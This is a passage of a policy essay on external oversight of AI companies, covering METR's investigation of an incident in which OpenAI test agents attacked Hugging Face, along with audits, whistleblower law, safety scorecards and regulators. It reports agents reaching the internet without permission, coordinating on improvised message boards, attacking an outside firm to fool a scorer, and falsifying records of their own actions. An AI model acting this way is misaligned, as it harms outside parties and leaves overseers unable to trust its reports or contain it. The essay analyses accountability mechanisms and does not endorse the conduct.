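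The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded some of the questions an outsider would most want answered, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the break-in went, and how well the company responded.

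OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by agents and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out this limitation in a draft, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much broader set, though it could easily have refused. METR said the extra data greatly strengthened its report.

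METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got them. Agents joined in even though they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

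This is much more than OpenAI could have shown by publishing another set of test scores. But the investigators couldn't run the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They estimated that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

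The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. The investigators took some time to notice its errors, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. METR saw no sign that it lied, but wasn't confident that it would have detected a lie.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR stood by its conclusions, but admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. An investigator who works by invitation has a reason to be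 agreeable even without a fee. American air-accident investigators, by contrast, have legal powers to obtain evidence.

### What OpenAI's own report added

OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) came out on the same day, 26 August. METR hadn't seen it in advance and hadn't checked its claims. It reveals more than METR's report about how OpenAI's staff behaved, because METR had agreed not to examine that. The company had several warnings:

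- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were communicating. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and added protections.
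- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents had set up a new message board by the next day.

OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It said the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood the messages' significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. California's lawsuit depends partly on whether the attack was foreseeable, and this timeline is more directly relevant to that question than METR's findings are.

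OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing facts that a plaintiff could use against it. But the report also contains reassurances that METR had no chance to test. For example, OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe, but METR's remit didn't include the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI didn't rely entirely on its own staff, because it engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but it chose that adviser too.

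The two reports also suggest different remedies. Much of OpenAI's plan concerns tighter security and monitoring. Researchers told Axios that security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). METR's finding that the agents knowingly went beyond their task supports this view, because it suggests a problem with how the models behave as well as how OpenAI confines them. OpenAI also plans changes to training, but METR had no mandate to assess them.

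### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic permanently, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would offer similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these "embedded" evaluators would watch models develop during training, talk to employees and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. They could also report incidents. Unlike an investigator who arrives after an attack, an embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the 27 June alert while there was still time to object.

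The first team started at Anthropic in October. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms followed a dispute over control of what outside reviewers publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control because they feared losing trade secrets.

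Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. The lowest is for narrow investigations, and evaluators in it need Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier gives evaluators more information, and publication rights similar to METR's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards, but for now it could stop SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable review.

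METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it found that the report didn't give enough evidence for this conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under the new arrangement, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

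That is a respectable reason, since publishing better methods for automating AI research could make the AI race more dangerous. Withholding them would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR described the important redactions and listed which evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to trust it. Readers had to take less on trust in the OpenAI investigation, where METR saw far less of the company but could publish nearly everything that mattered. As evaluators gain access to more secrets, the public may find it harder to check their work.

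METR's finances are fairly independent of the companies it assesses. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But David Sacks and other critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, but METR could answer part of the criticism by disclosing which donors and employees have a stake in the companies it evaluates.

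The team's small size may be the more serious limitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expected six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up. His company works in AI security, so he has some interest in a larger market for this work. But the OpenAI investigation supports his point, because three people there couldn't read the records of a single incident without handing most of the work to an AI model.

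OpenAI has also started to disclose more on its own. In September it published six reports on unexpected or worrying model behaviour and promised to publish them regularly, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. The reports are useful, but OpenAI decides which incidents to include.

### Anthropic's programme with Accenture

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September, before the METR team started. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up independent evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic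 can hire other evaluators.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, even though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that the work is urgent and no shared fund exists yet. That is reasonable for a short period, but the arrangement has no required end date.

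Anthropic and Accenture also have a commercial deal, announced in December 2025, under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would train on Claude and the two companies would invest jointly in a centre to develop products based on it. On the day of the evaluation announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture doesn't seem to meet that condition.

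Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic. Even $1 billion in fees spread over five years would be less than 0.3% of its annual revenue of around $70 billion. But Accenture also sells services built on Claude, and a finding that Claude was unsafe could frighten those clients. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet this standard and still have a good reason to protect Claude's reputation.

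Anthropic said in October that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights. So for now, Accenture, which Anthropic pays, has less freedom to criticise the company publicly than METR, which covers its own costs.

### A small market for evaluation

Outside evaluators can cause incidents as well as investigate them. The four breaches by Anthropic's models all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had to search about 481 million transcripts to find the breaches, and it didn't discover one from January until August. Miscommunication between the two companies was partly to blame.

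Irregular, a contractor that builds security tests for AI models, was involved in test incidents at several companies, not just Anthropic. This doesn't establish that Irregular was careless, since a company that runs many of the industry's most dangerous tests will probably be involved in many of its accidents. Developers also remain responsible for where their models run.

Relying on a few specialists is risky. If five developers use the same contractor's test environment, one mistake could expose all five, rather than just one as it would if each had built its own, and comparing their results might not reveal it. A small contractor may also find it hard to criticise a client that provides a large share of its income, and a developer that wants a second opinion has few other evaluators to choose from. Accenture could help by funding training for more evaluators, even if it isn't the ideal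 judge of Anthropic.

Evaluators with deep access are also attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Still, six people with employee-level access to Anthropic's systems need to be about as secure as Anthropic's own staff.

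### The case for audits

None of this work is an audit in the strict sense, because no agreed standard defines an acceptable result. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, gave a reason for more rigorous outside scrutiny. He argued that Anthropic writes good rules and explains its major decisions but remains vulnerable in monitoring its own failures. In corporate scandals from the 1970s to the 2020s, he wrote, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it doesn't monitor every deployment of its models and may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

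More model tests wouldn't fix this, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested. An auditor could instead examine what the company's staff did when something went wrong.

In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, published in The Korea Times, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed applying rules similar to those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to AI developers' most important safety controls. The Act requires managers of American public companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and many of these companies must also have an outside auditor verify them. Zhang would also have regulators scrutinise serious weaknesses in the safety controls.

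Suppose a standard required staff to stop any test in which an agent broke out of its environment, and to inform a named executive within a day. An auditor could then check how staff responded to each alert over six months. At OpenAI, the auditor would have found the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the test continue. Unless the audit had taken place in the following two weeks, it would have come too late to help Hugging Face. But managers who know that an auditor will read the log have a reason to take the next alert more seriously.

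### State bills on auditors

State legislators have taken up outside checks on AI too, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with SB 813 and AB 1405. The two California bills took quite different approaches in their 2025 versions:

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covered | Developers that chose to seek certification | People and firms that audit AI systems |
| Standard | Safety plans written by private certifiers and approved by the state | Rules of conduct for auditors |
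| Main incentive | Some protection from lawsuits over injury or property damage | Enrolment with the state, and a way for the public to report misconduct |

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 would have required a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, a developer that did not participate would have gone without the bill's legal protection. AB 1405, which would have started enrolling auditors in 2027, could have made audits more trustworthy, but demand for them would have had to come from other laws or contracts.

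The June 2026 draft in Congress was tougher, requiring audits every six months. The later FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own audit requirements, so a weak federal requirement could also prevent stronger state ones.

### Immature standards and paying clients

One objection to mandatory audits is that nobody yet knows what to audit against. Researchers disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive its users, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. An auditor might have to use the company's own safety policy as the standard, and the company can rewrite that policy. A clean opinion could then mislead people, because it would show only that the company had followed its own weak rules.

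This is a strong argument against certifying a model as "safe", but a much weaker one against auditing ordinary controls. Auditors don't need a scientific breakthrough to check whether a company investigated its alerts, restricted access to dangerous models or obtained the approvals its policy requires. Legislators could start with these checks and leave the harder judgements about models to evaluators, who can explain their uncertainty instead of signing an opinion.

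The objection about payment is harder to answer, because a company that pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to keep the contract knows this. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company. SB 813 had a similar weakness, because developers could have looked for the most lenient certifier, although the state could have withdrawn a certifier's approval.

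Paying auditors from a shared fund would help, particularly if someone other than the developer assigned them, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. METR took no fee from OpenAI and still worried about discouraging future invitations, because it depended on OpenAI for access. To remove that pressure, a law would have to give auditors a right to enter the company and see its records, and stop the company from choosing its auditors.

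## Employees, journalists and public scorecards

Employees already have the access that outside evaluators must negotiate for. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May 2026, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The public learned of this only when the company published its own report in August. An employee who wanted to report it earlier could have gone to the board, a regulator or a journalist, each with a different legal risk.

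### What keeps employees quiet

AI companies generally make employees sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal internal information. These have a reasonable purpose, since they keep valuable secrets, such as how a company trained its best model, from rivals. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, faulted Meta for actively enforcing one.

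American companies can't lawfully use such contracts to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. But an employee may not know this, or may not want to test it in court.

Employees may also fear losing money. Much of a researcher's pay comes as equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years, and a researcher who resigns in protest usually gives up whatever hasn't vested. Even vested equity in a private company is hard to sell, because staff often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Anthropic has had less control over when employees can sell since its listing, because they can sell vested shares on the stock market once any waiting period ends.

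Most whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal conduct, which leaves a gap when conduct is dangerous but legal. Suppose a company cuts a safety test from four weeks to one. If no law sets a minimum and the company hasn't promised one, a researcher who reports the cut may have no protection, however dangerous the model is. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this argument in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related concerns, to provide an anonymous way to raise those concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

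### OpenAI's exit agreements

A few weeks before that letter, Kelsey Piper of Vox had revealed the main terms of the agreement OpenAI asked departing employees to sign (quoted in Willison, 2024). It barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

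The contract was hard to expose because it forbade the people who signed it to mention it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left without signing, was one of the few who could speak freely. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he also wrote that it should never have been in any company document. Vox then published a second report based on internal documents, including incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023. Those papers were for the entity that handled employees' equity, and they gave OpenAI broad power to take that equity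 back.

On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this released "a majority" of past employees. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong post, wondered whether prominent safety researchers were among them, since anyone still bound could not say so.

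Journalism got a result here faster than a lawsuit could have. The evidence was a contract that OpenAI couldn't plausibly dispute, and its terms threatened the savings of staff the company needed to keep. A reporter with evidence of a rushed safety test would probably have less effect, because the company could argue that the test was adequate and employees would have less personal reason to object.

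### What documents can establish

The largest collection of such evidence about one developer is *The OpenAI Files*, which two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published in June 2025. It brings together court filings, company documents, news reports and statements by former insiders about OpenAI's restructuring, leadership, safety practices and directors' conflicts of interest. Most of this material was already public but scattered. Readers can compare what the company promised in one year with what it did in another, and look up the original documents.

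OpenAI's exit agreements prove what the company could have done to former employees, but not how many people kept quiet because of them. Altman's signature on the incorporation papers proves that he approved them. It doesn't prove that he lied, because he could have signed a long legal document without noticing the clause.

Statements by former colleagues are weaker evidence than contracts, particularly about someone's honesty, because people who left after a dispute may remember it unfairly. The groups also chose material that raised concerns, so the collection can't show how often OpenAI behaved well. A lawsuit can fill some of these gaps because a court can order a company to hand over records and have witnesses questioned under oath, as happened in Musk's case. OpenAI also subpoenaed one of its critics, the Midas Project, in that case, which could make other groups and their sources more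 cautious.

### What whistleblower law covers

California and the European Union now protect some people who report dangers from AI, and a bill in Congress would do so across the United States.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Covers the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Bill in the US Senate |
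| **People protected** | Mainly employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **Disclosures protected** | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses and failures to address serious dangers |
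| **Remedy** | Court orders and attorney's fees | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 partly closes the gap for conduct that breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects any employee under a California contract who reports a violation of it. When a catastrophic risk doesn't involve a violation, the act protects only "covered employees" who report it, meaning those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear exactly who counts. A researcher who tests models for hacking ability probably does, but an engineer who comes across an alarming log while fixing a server may not.

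The danger also has to be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This part of the act wouldn't protect an employee who believed that a chatbot was encouraging suicides, even if the chatbot endangered hundreds of users, because each death would be a separate incident. Other laws might still protect that employee.

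According to the text on FindLaw, SB 53 also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who took the same evidence to a newspaper would have to look for protection elsewhere. The law forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making the protected reports, so a developer can no longer use an exit agreement to stop them from telling the attorney general.

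Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must give the person who made a report monthly updates and send officers and directors quarterly summaries. This gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. But a quarterly summary can arrive too late. If someone at OpenAI had used the channel after the later alert of 27 June, the directors might not have heard about it until after the attack two weeks later.

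Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the law's narrow coverage and incomplete remedies. Successful plaintiffs can recover attorney's fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer but may not compensate them for a lost career.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People who work with a developer can use it anonymously, and the office can send them questions. The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. In some cases the directive also protects people who go to the press, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. An engineer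 in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but would probably struggle to use European employment law against an American employer.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect a much wider group than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. His office argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage employees from going to the government, including Congress. Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

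The bill has made little progress despite this support. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed it still in committee, where only one of the 23 members had cosponsored it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Letters and resignations in 2026

Employees can also put pressure on a company without revealing secrets, by objecting together or by leaving. In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the speed of development. Amodei and Altman both endorsed slower development in September. The letter may have helped persuade them, but the attack on Hugging Face became public in the same month and gave them another strong reason to change their position.

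Employees had a clearer effect when their objections led Brockman to drop his second donation to Leading the Future. But this was one person's donation, and cancelling it cost OpenAI nothing. Slowing research would cost the company far more, and many employees would lose money too.

Individual resignations have achieved less. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 and criticised the company in *The New York Times* for introducing advertising to ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. Both drew public attention to decisions that OpenAI had already made, but there is no sign that either reversed one. A resignation also removes a critic from the company, although Paul Christiano returned with more power when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board five years after leaving.

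### How two scorecards grade the companies

Public scorecards compile scattered disclosures to put pressure on companies. Of the two best known, the Foundation Model Transparency Index grades what companies disclose, and the AI Safety Index grades how responsibly they seem to behave.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator is whether the company discloses a whistleblower protection policy. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They discussed their disagreements, then let companies respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

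The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept nine unchanged, made some of the others stricter and assessed a different group of companies. Better evidence for their conclusion that transparency has deteriorated comes from companies that stopped disclosing something they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

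Scores also depend on whether companies cooperate. Only seven companies submitted reports, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The agent found information that the human team had missed on about 13 indicators per company. A company that doesn't take part may therefore lose points because researchers miss public information that is hard to find.

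The AI Safety Index relies much more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave nine companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators within each area as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

| Developer | Overall safety grade, 2026 | Governance grade, 2026 | Change in transparency score, 2024–2025 |
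|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | −5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | −14 |
| Google | C (2.01) | C− | −6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | −29 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | Not scored in 2024 |

(The safety index grades Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.)

Averaging a company's grades can hide a serious weakness. In Anthropic's overall grade, a B+ for sharing information partly offsets a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. But publishing more about a model doesn't by itself make the model easier to control. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warned that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

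The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect its own positions. One is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A careful developer that rejected the ban and ignored the survey could lose marks for both. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and the institute publishes its evidence, so readers can form their own view.

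Both scorecards rely mainly on what companies say about themselves. The safety index, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a risk assessment. The index's experts had credited OpenAI with a broad set of tests and extensive outside testing, but they couldn't see whether staff responded properly to alarms.

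### Whether a poor score changes conduct

The best evidence that scores change companies' conduct comes from the early transparency indices. The average score on the same 100 indicators rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in the second, in May 2024. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it only clarified that a question didn't apply to them, but several companies also disclosed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their models.

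The effect didn't last, and participation halved in the next edition. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and one company told the researchers that its team was too busy. xAI had answered earlier safety index surveys but didn't answer the one in 2026. Its overall grade fell from a D to an F, but a developer can ignore a bad grade if its founder controls it and its customers don't object.

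Whistleblowing policies have improved slightly. In 2025, *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that OpenAI was the only major developer to have published its policy, and only after public pressure. Anthropic had also published its policy by the time of the 2026 index. The index and the campaign may both have influenced Anthropic, but SB 53 was also about to require an internal reporting channel. The 2026 reviewers still found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta didn't match their policies.

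Scores have done less to hold companies to expensive commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Anthropic still kept its C+ and first place. The experts graded against absolute standards and criticised the retreat, but it was one of many practices they weighed, so a company can drop an important pledge without its overall grade changing.

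Customers may influence AI companies' transparency more than public scorecards do. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers on transparency, all sell mainly to businesses, which often ask detailed questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

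## Regulators and parliamentary inquiries

xAI lost only a grade when it left the AI Safety Index's survey unanswered. If it ignored a formal request from the European Commission, the Commission could fine it. Several public bodies turned powers like this on AI developers in 2026, after the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

| Body | What it can demand | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
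|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, safety measures, withdrawal of a model | Set in each request | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, written answers and testimony | Set in each demand | Usually none for a first offence; about $53,000 for each violation of an earlier order |
| US Senate committees | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Set in each subpoena | For contempt, a year in prison and a $100,000 fine |
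| California, under SB 53 | Published safety policies and incident reports | 15 days for a critical safety incident, 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | 72 hours for a safety incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Australian parliamentary committees | Documents and testimony | Set in each summons | For contempt, six months in prison, or a fine of A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company |

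Only the European fine grows with the size of the company. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and will reach $50.2 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matches the third quarter's $17 billion. A European fine in 2027 could then reach 3% of that total, or about $1.5 billion, which is 11 days of revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about ten minutes of revenue. The state would have to prove some 1,500 violations to reach the European maximum.

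### The EU's AI Office

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, couldn't penalise them until 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

1. The office can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer can bring the full 3% fine, according to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.
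2. If the answers are insufficient, or the office is investigating a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and demand access, including to source code.
3. It can require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer may offer commitments at the last stage, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This would be quicker than a long case, but the public might never learn whether the company had broken the law.

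On 29 August, the office used its power to request information for the first time. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release, and the Commission didn't name the recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

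In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the EU AI Office had sent requests about security and outside evaluation. Euronews reported that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the summer's breaches. The office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report.

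The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Even if proceedings open soon, a fine could be years away. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within four months of the rules taking effect, but it didn't fine the company until two years later.

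The case also faces a legal obstacle. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover models that escaped during tests. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

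The official's reading makes sense as policy, since the exemption is hard to justify once a test harms outsiders. But the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and a court may doubt that the Act covers it. The Commission would probably have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part.

Some uses of AI carry higher fines. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that make sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban risk a fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

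### The FTC and Congress

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act if a developer misleads customers about safety, but it has no general power to approve models. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

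Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. It sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and planned to subpoena other organisations later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A company can contest a demand, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce it.

These cases often end in a settlement that binds the company for years. The FTC can seek fines if the company later violates the settlement, so the agency is better at preventing repeat offences than at punishing initial ones.

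Members of Congress often begin with a letter, which a company can ignore. House members asked OpenAI for its logs of the Hugging Face attack by 24 August, and the company supplied only some, a week late. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) took this as a sign that OpenAI was unlikely to comply fully with later requests. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

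Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation on 9 September. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He complained that OpenAI had redacted important details and that METR's team couldn't question the internal model behind 95% of the agents' attack activity. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

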